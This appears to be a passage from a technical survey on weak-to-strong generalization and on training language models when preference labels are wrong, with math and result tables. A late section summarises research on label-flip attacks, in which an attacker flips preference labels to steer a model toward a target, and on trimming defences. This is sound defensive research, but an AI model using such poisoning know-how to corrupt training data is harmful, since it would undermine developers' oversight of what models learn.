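Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, work out how much better for tasks where the label is a number, such as a security score. Let $f$ be the true score, $g$ the supervisor's score and $s$ the student's. The student chooses $s$ from a set $V$ of functions it can express, so as to make the average squared difference from $g$ as small as possible. If $V$ contains $f$ and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$, then

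$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2}_{\text{student's error}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(g-f)^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(s-g)^2}_{\text{misfit}}$$

The misfit is how much the student still disagrees with the supervisor after training. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

The proof is geometric. Since $V$ is convex, it contains the whole line segment from $s$ to $f$. The student has already chosen the point of $V$ closest to $g$, so a small step from $s$ towards $f$ cannot bring it any closer. This means that $\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)] \ge 0$. Expanding the supervisor's error gives

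$$\mathbb{E}(g-f)^2 = \mathbb{E}(g-s)^2 + \mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(s-g)]$$

and dropping the last term, which is never negative, leaves the inequality.

$V$ is convex when a developer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a final linear layer. It generally isn't when training changes the whole network, as most fine-tuning does. The theorem also covers only squared loss, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to cross-entropy. For classes that aren't convex, the student combines $k$ strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as $k$ grows.

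The assumption that $V$ contains the truth is harder to drop. If the best function in $V$ has an error of $\varepsilon$, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that term is 0.1 times a constant and could be as large as the supervisor's entire error. Charikar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the supervisor, rather than the student, had the better representation. The misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. So disagreement with the supervisor is a sign of improvement only if the student can represent the truth.

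In tests on predicting properties of molecules, the gain followed the misfit closely. For one property, the paper reports results for eight supervisors of different sizes, and the student with the lowest value of supervisor's error minus misfit was also the most accurate. However, its error was 1.07, while that difference was 0.90. All eight students had errors above this simple bound, so the extra terms matter in practice. The rule also has limited use for choosing between students, because measuring the supervisor's error takes correct labels, which could be used to measure the students' errors directly.

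The inequality guarantees no improvement over the annotators if the student can reproduce their mistakes exactly, as it might with a preference for tidy comments. The misfit is then zero, so the bound on the student's error equals the annotators' error.

### How correctly labelled neighbours fix wrong labels

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains the improvement for classification by looking at similar examples. Its test case is film reviews labelled by a crude rule: positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and unlabelled otherwise. A negative review that mentions an "incredible" waste of money gets the wrong label, but many of its paraphrases contain "horrible" and get the right one. A student that gives paraphrases the same answer can't copy the wrong label without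 contradicting the correct ones.

A student is robust on an example if it gives the same answer to the example and all its neighbours, which here are its paraphrases. The expansion $c$ measures how well the wrongly labelled examples of a class connect to the correctly labelled ones. Suppose the student is right and robust on a share $u$ of the correctly labelled examples. If $u$ is not too small, at least a share $cu$ of the wrongly labelled examples have a neighbour among those examples.

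Suppose the rule mislabels 11% of negative reviews, $c$ is 0.85, and a fully robust student is right on 95% of the correctly labelled reviews. At least 0.85 × 0.95, or 81%, of the mislabelled reviews then have a neighbour on which the student is right, so the student is right about them too. Its total error is at most 0.89 × 0.05 + 0.11 × 0.19, or about 6.5%, compared with 11% for the labels.

The theorem puts this in terms of the student's disagreement with its labels. If α is the share of wrong labels in a class, below one half, and ρ the share of examples on which the student is not robust, then for a student that fits its labels reasonably well

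$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with labels} + \alpha\Big(1-\frac{3c}{2}\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

Lang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on frozen text representations and estimated $c$ with machine-written paraphrases. Each error is the highest from five training runs. The bounds omit the term in ρ and come from a slightly tighter version of the formula.

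| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels (α) | 11% | 33% |
| Measured expansion ($c$) | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the labels | 12% | 29% |
| Bound on the student's error | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error | 4% | 35% |
| Student's error on unlabelled reviews | 16% | 29% |

The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones, where errors were more common and less well connected to correct labels. It also did much better than guessing on reviews the rule had left unlabelled. The choice of student matters as much as the labels, because a classifier that only counts words could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", reproduce the rule perfectly and learn nothing else.

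This bound permits more error as the student disagrees more with the labels, whereas the misfit inequality permits less. The two results make different assumptions about the student. Charikar and colleagues assume it is the best fit to the labels within a set that contains the truth, so whatever it fails to fit must be the supervisor's error. Lang and colleagues allow any student that fits reasonably well, including one that disagrees with correct labels. A developer therefore can't use the amount of disagreement with annotators alone to tell whether a student has improved.

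The neighbours of a leaky payment program with tidy comments might be versions of it with untidy comments. If annotators reject those versions, a student that ignores the comments will learn to reject the tidy one too. If annotators miss the leak in every version, all the neighbours have the same wrong label, so the student has nothing to correct it with.

### Stopping before the student learns the errors

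A student can also outperform its supervisor for a time and then lose the advantage. On ChatGPT's preference data, Burns and colleagues found that when student and supervisor were close in size, accuracy typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had seen all its training data once. Accuracy fell because the student was learning how its supervisor errs, not because of ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen repeatedly.

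In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyse a small network in which this happens. Their setting is like a collection of dog pictures in which some show the face, some the tail, and some both. The supervisor can use only faces, so it guesses when a picture shows just a tail. When both are visible, it uses the face to label the picture correctly, and the student can learn to recognise tails from those pictures. They prove that with plenty of data, the student can reach almost zero true error while still disagreeing with many of its training labels. When they trained it until it fitted every label, its error returned to about the supervisor's level. With less data, but not too little, a student that fits every label can still generalise almost perfectly.

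Training speed provides a more general explanation. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) splits the supervisor's labels into components that the student learns at different speeds. After training for time $t$, the student has learned a share $1-e^{-\psi_i t}$ of component $i$, where $\psi_i$ is that component's speed. With speeds of 1 and 0.01, the student has learned 99% of the fast component and 5% of the slow one at $t=5$, and over 99% of both by $t=500$.

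In the paper's model, the supervisor is a network with too few neurons, and its errors are mostly in the components that the student learns slowly. A student that stops training in time learns the fast, mostly correct components before it picks up the errors in the slow ones. If the target has a total size of 1, the student's error can fall to roughly the square of the supervisor's, so a supervisor with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of around 0.01. No stopping time reduces the error below that square, and if training never stops, the student becomes identical to the supervisor. These results rely on an approximation that closely matched the paper's simulations.

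The best time to stop depends on the task. If part of the correct answer is slow to learn, the student starts copying the supervisor's errors before learning that part. In one such case, the student's error falls only to the 5/3 power of the supervisor's. If the supervisor could not represent a part, the student does not learn it at any stopping time, although this student has no pretraining from which it might have learned that part. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) points out that a pretrained student trained too long on the supervisor's labels can forget a harder skill that it already had.

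Early stopping can't help if the error is what the student learns first, as it may well be with a preference for tidy comments.

Even when stopping training early would help, the usual way of choosing when to stop fails. Developers normally hold back some labelled data and stop when accuracy on it peaks. If the same annotators labelled that data, copying their errors raises the measured accuracy, and training continues for too long. Burns and colleagues measured the effect by using correct labels to choose the stopping point, which they describe as cheating. On preference data, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points over the end of training. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points over the end of training and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels. The benefit was smaller with the confidence loss, which already discourages copying.

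A developer who knows the correct answers to some items can use them to decide when to stop training. With 200 items, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about three points, which is small enough to detect a large fall in accuracy but too large to locate the peak. Items used this way can't also serve as the final test. They may be easier than the rest of the work, where the student could start copying errors at a different time.

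### Scores and good/bad marks

The simplest way to use annotators' ratings of single answers is to fine-tune on the answers they accept. Suppose half of a model's programs are correct, and annotators accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A quarter of the accepted programs will then be wrong, and fine-tuning will train the model to reproduce them. If annotators instead accept 48% of the wrong programs, as student programmers did in the study by Wen and colleagues after the model was trained with reinforcement learning, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises to 35%.

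Filtering also throws away the rejected answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses both kinds. It takes its name from two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains against losses. Let

$$u = \beta\left(\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - z_0\right)$$

where $z_0$ is an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference model on average. A positive $u$ means that training has raised the probability of this answer by more than that baseline. The loss on one answer is

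$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_G\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) & \text{if the mark is good}\\[2pt] \lambda_B\,\sigma(u) & \text{if the mark is bad}\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_G$ and $\lambda_B$ set how much each kind of mark counts. Unlike DPO, the method doesn't need pairs of answers, so a developer can train directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

The effect of wrong marks follows from the formula. If a share $p$ of annotators mark an answer good and both weights are 1, the average loss is

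$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big) + (1-p)\,\sigma(u) = p + (1-2p)\,\sigma(u)$$

Training pushes $u$ up as far as it can when $p$ is above one half, and down when $p$ is below. KTO therefore acts like a majority vote. Random errors at a rate $\eta$ multiply the push by $1-2\eta$, which weakens it but leaves its direction unchanged. But if 60% of annotators approve a leaky program, training will keep making it more probable. An ordinary logistic loss would instead settle at $u = \log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41.

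The weights can make the vote stricter. Training favours an answer only when $p$ is greater than $\lambda_B/(\lambda_G+\lambda_B)$, so if $\lambda_B$ is four times $\lambda_G$, the answer needs good marks from more than 80% of annotators. This is useful when accepting a leaky program is much worse than rejecting a sound one, but it doesn't help if nobody notices the leak.

Unlike DPO, KTO also gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict what the model has learned, whether those labels are mistakes or useful corrections. The size of a KTO step is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, which is 0.25 at $u=0$ and only 0.018 at $u=-4$. If an annotator marks an answer good after training has made it much less likely, that mark has little effect. The corresponding DPO factor rises from 0.5 for a tied pair to 0.98 for a pair with a margin of four points against the label. KTO's smaller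 steps give no protection from mistaken labels at the start of training, when $u$ is zero for every answer.

Annotators also use numerical scales differently. A strict reviewer may give a sound program 3 out of 5 while a lenient one gives a leaky program 4, even though both would prefer the sound one if they saw the programs together. A reward model that fits these scores will learn the wrong order. One person's standards can drift too, as in the environmental image study, where coarse good/poor marks were more stable than exact ones.

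Subtracting each annotator's average score removes a constant difference in strictness, but only if everyone rates work of similar quality. Otherwise, an annotator who was given bad programs will look strict, and the adjustment will raise those programs' scores. Having everyone rate the same few items avoids this. The correction may help little on expert work, since differences in strictness between physicians accounted for little of the variation in HealthBench grades.

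When one annotator compares two answers, that annotator's strictness cancels out. Comparisons can also be easier to get right than marks. If good and bad answers are equally common, a mark with a 30% error rate carries about 0.12 bits of information, and a comparison with a 10% error rate carries 0.53. The comparison therefore provides more information per answer read. If the error rates are equal, marks are a better use of the annotator's time. Marks can also record that both programs leak, which a comparison can't.

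### Relabelling with the strong model

A developer can have the strong model replace wrong labels instead of using a training method that tolerates them. The confidence loss does something similar during training by mixing the strong model's own predictions into the labels.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* describes a two-round training method for mathematics problems. The weak model answers each question ten times, and the developer keeps the questions on which it most often reaches the same answer. The strong model trains on these and then answers the questions that were left out. The developer adds its most consistent answers to the training set and trains a fresh copy of the original strong model on the combined set. The second round is meant to restore hard questions that the filtering removed. In one dataset, strict filtering had lowered the average difficulty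 from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale.

| Strong model and test | All weak labels | After filtering | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH (competition mathematics) | 18.2% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek 67B, GSM8K | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from filtering. Relabelling helped in all four cases, but only slightly. On the 500-question MATH test, it added three to six correct answers.

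Somerstep and colleagues relabel the training data before fine-tuning. They put several of the weak model's answers into the strong model's prompt as examples and ask it to write a new answer to a question. In the pirate task, Falcon-7B had named the wrong actor as Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 picked up the pirate style from the examples but named the right actor, Paul Newman. The researchers prove that, in a simple mathematical model, the error after fine-tuning on such answers falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

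The proof assumes that the weak answers are correct apart from random noise, and that the strong model answers correctly once it has identified the kind of answer wanted. Style and facts are easy to separate in the pirate task. But if every example in the prompt is a payment program with tidy comments and a leak, the strong model may treat the leak as part of the request. Ye and colleagues' iterative label refinement uses comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace.

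### Several weak supervisors

A developer with several annotators or weak models has to decide how much to trust each. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that giving the most weight to the most accurate one can be a mistake. The student in the paper is linear, like a final layer on a frozen network, and it inherits only the errors it can represent.

A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student. Suppose supervisor A has an error of 0.10, all of it in features that the student can represent, while supervisor B has an error of 0.20, of which the student can represent only 0.03. If the student can also represent the truth, its error will be 0.10 after learning from A and 0.03 after learning from B. The misfit, which is the part of the supervisor's error that the student does not copy, is zero for A and 0.17 for B. In Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between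 a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

No amount of unlabelled data is enough to identify the better supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students' predictions are the same, but the correct answers differ. The best weights for the two supervisors are 5/8 and 3/8 in one world and the reverse in the other.

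A small number of correct labels is enough to choose good weights for the supervisors. If the correct labels are coded as +1 and −1, using $n$ of them to choose weights for $m$ supervisors adds at most $(m-1)/n$ to the student's expected squared error, compared with the best possible weights. For five supervisors and 200 labels, that is 0.02. This bound depends on the number of supervisors and not on the size of the student, so correct labels are much more useful for choosing weights than as training data. Li and Cai prove this for linear students with squared loss and test it only on synthetic data. Fine-tuning a whole network breaks the linearity that the calculation depends on.

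### Learning from how a weak model changed

All of these methods start from the weak supervisor's answers, which reflect its limits as well as anything useful it has learned. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, pass on only the change that reinforcement learning made to the weak model. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and a teacher model supplies its own probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. Feng and colleagues instead use two versions of the teacher, from before and after its reinforcement learning, and reward the student according to

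$$\Delta(y\mid x) = \log P_{\text{after}}(y\mid x) - \log P_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)$$

with a KL penalty, weighted by α, that holds the student close to its own starting point. This is the DPO identity used in reverse. If the small model was trained with reward $r$ and penalty weight β, and training reached the optimum, then Δ equals $r/\beta$ plus a constant for each prompt. The two versions together therefore contain the reward, even if the developer no longer has it.

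Suppose reinforcement learning raised the small model's probability of checking its work from 0.1 to 0.3, and the student already checks with probability 0.5. A student that imitates the small model will drop to 0.3. Training the student with Δ as the reward and α = 1 instead multiplies its odds of checking by the same factor that reinforcement learning multiplied the small model's, which raises its probability of checking to 0.79.

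The small model in the main experiment had 1.5 billion parameters. The scores are percentages averaged over repeated attempts at AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

| Model | AIME 2024, before → after | AIME 2025, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, direct distillation | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B, direct distillation | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
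| Qwen3-4B, direct distillation | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

Two of the students started out better than the small model and still improved. Ordinary distillation from the same small model lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7 to about 50. The method also took less computation than training the larger model directly. On 32 processors, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one, while the transfer took about four hours on eight processors. For the same number of steps, training the small model and transferring the change made the larger model more accurate than training it directly.

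The signal is reliable only on text that the small models can evaluate. When the student writes something to which both versions assign very low probability, Δ can be large and meaningless. After 40 training steps, one student scored 48.8 when trained on answers of up to 2,000 tokens and 45.6 when trained on answers of up to 6,000, possibly because the small models were less reliable late in a long answer. The best penalty weight also varied between pairs of models, and a higher average reward did not reliably mean higher accuracy.

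The main limitation for superalignment is that the small models learned from problems whose answers a program could check. The experiments therefore show how to reuse a sound reward with little compute, but they do not test learning from flawed labels. If annotators had rewarded the small model for tidy comments, Δ would contain that reward too. Subtracting the earlier version removes the small model's old habits, but any error it learned from its annotators still passes to the student.

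## Learning from pair-wise preferences when some labels are wrong

Comparisons are the other main source of training labels, and DPO learns from them directly. Its loss on a pair depends on a single number, the scaled margin $m$, which is β times the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO formula. A model with margin $m$ in favour of an answer gives that answer a probability of σ(m) of being the better one. If annotators pick the better answer in a share $q$ of labels on some kind of pair, the average loss is

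$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

and is lowest at $\sigma(m)=q$. Suppose one program is plainly better than the other, but 20% of labels are randomly flipped. A model trained on many such pairs becomes 80% sure of the right order, when it should be nearly certain. Random flips at a rate below one half therefore weaken what DPO learns but do not reverse it.

### Two corrections for random flips

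Both standard corrections use the loss on the pair as labelled, $\ell$, and the loss on the same pair with the two answers swapped, $\ell'$. The conservative loss, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a weighted sum:

$$\ell_{\text{con}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell + \varepsilon\,\ell'$$

It treats every label as only $1-\varepsilon$ certain, so a model has nothing to gain from greater confidence than that. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a loss that recovers the correct value on average. Let $L$ be the loss for the true order and $L'$ the loss for the reversed order. Each label is wrong with probability ε, so

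$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]=(1-\varepsilon)L+\varepsilon L', \qquad \mathbb{E}[\ell']=\varepsilon L+(1-\varepsilon)L'$$

Multiplying the left equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the right one by ε, then subtracting, cancels $L'$ and leaves $(1-2\varepsilon)L$. The robust loss is therefore

$$\ell_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell-\varepsilon\,\ell'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For example, a pair might have a margin of 2 in favour of the better answer, with ε = 0.2. If the label is correct, the loss is 0.127 and its slope with respect to the margin is −0.119, so training increases the margin.

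| Loss | Label right (80%) | Label flipped (20%) | Average loss | Average push on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.527 | −0.081 |
| Conservative | 0.527 | 1.727 | 0.767 | −0.201 |
| Robust | −0.540 | 2.794 | 0.127 | +0.119 |

A margin of 2 corresponds to 88% confidence. Ordinary DPO pulls the margin back because only 80% of the labels agree with it, and the conservative loss pulls harder still. With unlimited data, the three losses lead to different probabilities for the right order:

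$$\text{DPO: } q \qquad \text{conservative: } (1-\varepsilon)q+\varepsilon(1-q) \qquad \text{robust: } \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For $q = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, these are 80%, 68% and 100%. All three are above one half whenever $q$ is, so the corrections change the model's confidence but not which answer it ranks higher.

The conservative loss has an advantage when data is limited, although it seems counterproductive here. Most pairs have only one label, and a large model may be able to fit each label separately. On a single label, the conservative loss is lowest when the model's confidence in that label is $1-\varepsilon$. The robust loss has no minimum, and at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it keeps falling by about 0.33 for each unit of margin, even if the label is wrong. Chowdhury and colleagues rule out unbounded margins by assuming bounded parameters. The robust loss corrects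 for wrong labels by averaging over many similar pairs, so a model that memorizes individual pairs gets little benefit from it.

### What the robust loss costs

Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ makes the loss noisier. In the example, a right label and a flipped one give robust losses 3.3 points apart, compared with 2 points under DPO. At ε = 0.4, the difference would be 10 points. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a model that is linear in $d$ features and trained on $n$ pairs, the error in the learned parameters is at most of order

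$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The resulting loss of reward is of the same order if the fine-tuned model's answers vary enough along every feature. To keep the bound as low as it would be with clean data, a developer needs $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is about 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4. These figures come from an upper bound, so training may need less data in practice.

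The theory assumes that the developer knows ε, but Chowdhury and colleagues tuned it by cross-validation. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) dataset of chatbot comparisons, they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. However, the held-out labels contain the same kinds of error as the training labels, so when errors are systematic, cross-validation favours the value of ε whose model best reproduces them.

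Measuring the error rate on items with known answers is safer, but a rate of 30% measured on 100 items could mean a true rate anywhere from 21% to 39%. Across that range, training needs 3 to 21 times as much data as it would with clean labels. A wrong value of ε also distorts the model's confidence. If the true flip rate is 10% but the developer sets ε to 0.3, the model will predict a 90 to 10 split for a pair on which people's actual preferences split 70 to 30.

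### Tests with random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the source of truth. Kong, Xu and colleagues later tested both corrections on two chatbot datasets, Golden HH and OASST1, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (2024). For the results below, both teams flipped 40% of the training labels at random. The scores for the chatbot datasets are reward accuracy on held-out data.

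| Task and model | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 Large (mean reward) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Golden HH, Llama 2 7B | 53% | 66% | 90% |
| Golden HH, phi-2 | 55% | 67% | 85% |
| OASST1, phi-2 | 52% | 49% | 45% |

The robust loss removed almost all the harm from flipped labels on film reviews, where training on clean labels also gave 0.99. It also did well on Golden HH, but on OASST1 it did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate from 10% to 40%. Kong and colleagues describe OASST1 as the more complex dataset. Even with only 10% of its labels flipped, no standard method got above about 67% on it, which suggests that the original labels were already hard to predict. Dataset size does not explain the failure, since OASST1 has more training pairs (17,939) than Golden HH (12,066).

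The conservative loss did better than DPO on Golden HH but worse on film reviews and on the original HH labels, to which Chowdhury and colleagues added no flips. On those original labels, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate by 46% over the fine-tuned starting model, the conservative loss by 39% and the robust loss by 51%.

### When the errors depend on the content

Suppose 90% of pairs are easy, with a flip rate of 5%, and 10% are hard, with a flip rate of 80%. The hard pairs might be payment programs in which the leaky version has the tidier comments. The average flip rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.125, so a developer who measures it correctly sets ε = 0.125. The table shows how much confidence in the right order each loss produces, given plenty of data.

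| Pairs | Labels that are right | DPO | Conservative | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (90%) | 95% | 95% | 84% | 100% |
| Hard (10%) | 20% | 20% | 28% | 10% |

On the hard pairs, the robust loss makes the model 90% confident in the wrong order, although only 80% of the labels support it. The correction assumes that one label in eight is wrong on every kind of pair, so it discounts some of the correct 20% as random mistakes. The conservative loss does less harm here, but only because it makes the model less confident about every pair.

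The same problem can be written as a formula. Let $h$ be the margin in favour of the truly better answer, before multiplication by β. A flip shifts the gradient of the DPO loss by $\beta\nabla h$, whatever the current margin. Zhu and colleagues express the total bias as an average over pairs with different flip probabilities η, which for DPO comes to $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\eta\nabla h]$. Putting this into the robust loss leaves a bias of

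$$\frac{\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta-\varepsilon)\nabla h\big]}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

This is zero if every pair has the same flip probability. Otherwise, the robust loss removes the part of the bias that comes from the average flip rate and magnifies the systematic part, by a third in the example.

A developer who knew η for each kind of pair could fix this. Setting ε to 0.8 for the hard pairs gives (0.2 − 0.8)/(1 − 1.6) = 1, so the model would learn the right order with full confidence. A rate above one half makes the robust loss favor the opposite of the label. But the developer would need known answers for pairs of exactly that kind and a way to recognize such pairs in the training data.

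Zhu and colleagues tested the mild systematic error that the Bradley–Terry model allows for, in which labels flip more often on near-ties. They compared it with random flips at the 40% noise level on HH. A GPT model judged the outputs, and DPO's win rate was about 53% in both cases. Three methods designed for noisy labels did better than DPO, but each had a win rate three to four percentage points lower when flips depended on content than when they were random. The test did not include pairs like the hard ones above, where most annotators choose the worse answer.

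### Reversing or dropping suspect labels

A developer can also look for the wrong labels instead of changing the loss. Suppose 30% of labels are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Dropping the flagged pairs leaves 69% of the data with an error rate of 8.7%. Reversing the flagged labels keeps all the data but leaves an error rate of 13%. If the remaining errors are random, then by the data requirement above, the original data is worth 16% as many clean pairs, the filtered data 47% and the reversed data 55%. Reversing is better here because 77% of the flagged labels are wrong. With a less accurate detector, dropping would be safer.

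Kong and colleagues' method, PerpCorrect, reverses labels. It uses perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a piece of text. For each pair, it computes

$$\log\text{PPL}(\text{chosen})-\log\text{PPL}(\text{rejected})$$

where PPL is the perplexity of the prompt and answer together. A high value means that the model finds the chosen answer less likely than the rejected one, so the label may be wrong. An untrained model's values do not separate right labels from wrong ones. Kong and colleagues therefore first train a copy of the model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels. They then fit two bell curves to the values for the whole dataset, one for right labels and one for wrong ones. The copy trains further on the pairs with the most extreme values, after reversing the labels that look wrong, and the process repeats. At the end, the method reverses every label on the suspect side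 of the point where the curves cross.

With 40% of the labels flipped at random, Llama 2 7B trained with DPO on the corrected data reached 95% on Golden HH, compared with 90% for the robust loss. On OASST1, where both corrected losses had failed, it reached 68%. The Golden HH result rose from 81% with 10 trusted pairs to 94% with 30, but only to 95% with 50 and 96% with 200. The method is slow because it computes the scores and retrains the copy several times, and the copy is as large as the model being trained.

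PerpCorrect depends on those trusted pairs to represent every kind of mistake. In the earlier example, a random sample of 50 would include only about five hard pairs. If the copy learned from the other 45 that tidy programs are better, it would score the mislabelled hard pairs as correctly labelled. Later rounds would add some of those pairs to its training data as reliable examples. A developer who suspects a particular mistake should include more trusted pairs that expose it.

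Zhu and colleagues compared filtering with several other approaches on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, after flipping 30% of labels at random. The figures are win rates judged by a GPT model, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Treatment of suspect pairs | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 56.8% | 46.3% |
| Conservative | Same correction for every pair | 60.5% | 46.9% |
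| Robust | Same correction for every pair | 62.1% | 50.4% |
| fDPO | Drops them | 60.7% | 48.7% |
| SamS | Selects pairs for each training batch | 64.8% | 53.8% |
| Dr. DPO | Gives each pair its own weight | 61.6% | 52.5% |
| PORT | Gives each token position its own weight | 67.6% | 53.6% |

Filtering does not consistently beat correcting the loss. SamS did better than the robust loss on both models, but fDPO did worse.

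PORT, Zhu and colleagues' own method, compares the two answers token by token. It ranks each token's probability among all the tokens in the batch and gives less weight to positions where the rejected answer's token ranks above the chosen answer's. It can therefore still learn from the sound parts of an answer with a local mistake. With the published settings, the weights range from about 1.1 to 2.0. Because they are all above 1, they have the same effect as a larger β, which may account for some of the improvement.

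PORT and PerpCorrect both discount labels that conflict with the model's own probabilities. If the model is biased toward tidy comments in the same way as the annotators, these methods will discount the few labels that are right.

### Trimming against the worst possible flips

A different approach is to limit the damage from any set of wrong labels without trying to find them. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who can flip up to $K$ of $N$ labels. They study models that are linear in fixed features. In such a model, flipping pair $i$ shifts its gradient by a vector of length

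$$s_i=\beta\,\big\|\psi(x_i,y_w)-\psi(x_i,y_l)\big\|$$

where ψ gives the features of an answer. This length does not depend on the label or on how far training has progressed, so a developer can compute it in advance. Trim-K removes the $K$ pairs with the largest values. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them smaller weights. For Trim-K, the error in the gradient is at most

$$\text{bias from removing good pairs} \;+\; \frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

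where δ is the largest $s_i$ among the pairs that remain. The bound makes no assumption about why the labels are wrong, so it covers systematic mistakes by honest annotators as well as sabotage.

Yang and colleagues tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons of Reddit posts, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels, so lower is better. When they flipped the pairs with the largest $s_i$, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. But Trim-K removes the pairs with the largest $s_i$, and in this test the developer's $K$ matched the attacker's, so it removed exactly the flipped labels.

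Trimming helped much less against a more realistic attack, which flipped labels to steer the model towards a particular target. Yang and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting parameters. With the penalty alone, the distance was 0.130. Adding Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.123, and adding Trim-K to 0.118. On three datasets, trimming combined with the penalty beat DPO when 20 to 30% of labels were flipped, but with fewer flips it could make results worse.

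The guarantee holds only if $K$ is at least the true number of wrong labels, so the developer again needs a good estimate of the flip rate. Trimming also tends to keep the pairs that matter most in the payment example, even when their labels are wrong, because two programs that differ in a single faulty line have similar features and a small $s_i$. A flipped label on such a pair has little effect on the total gradient, but these may be the only pairs from which the model could learn about leaks.

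### Small models as annotators

A developer can also have a small model learn from some human comparisons and label the rest. Burns and colleagues had tested only how well students predicted people's preferences. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, measured the quality of trained models' answers. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on half of the HH comparisons and had it label the other half. They then trained larger OPT models with fine-tuning and DPO on either these labels or the original human ones.

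A separate reward model scored every student slightly higher when the student was trained on the small model's labels than when it was trained on human labels. A 1.3-billion-parameter student scored 4.84 and 4.63, respectively, and a 13-billion-parameter student scored 6.91 and 6.69. GPT-4 judged the two kinds of student to be about equal. Using a larger annotator made little difference. The 1.3-billion-parameter student scored only 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which had received instructions but no training on the dataset.

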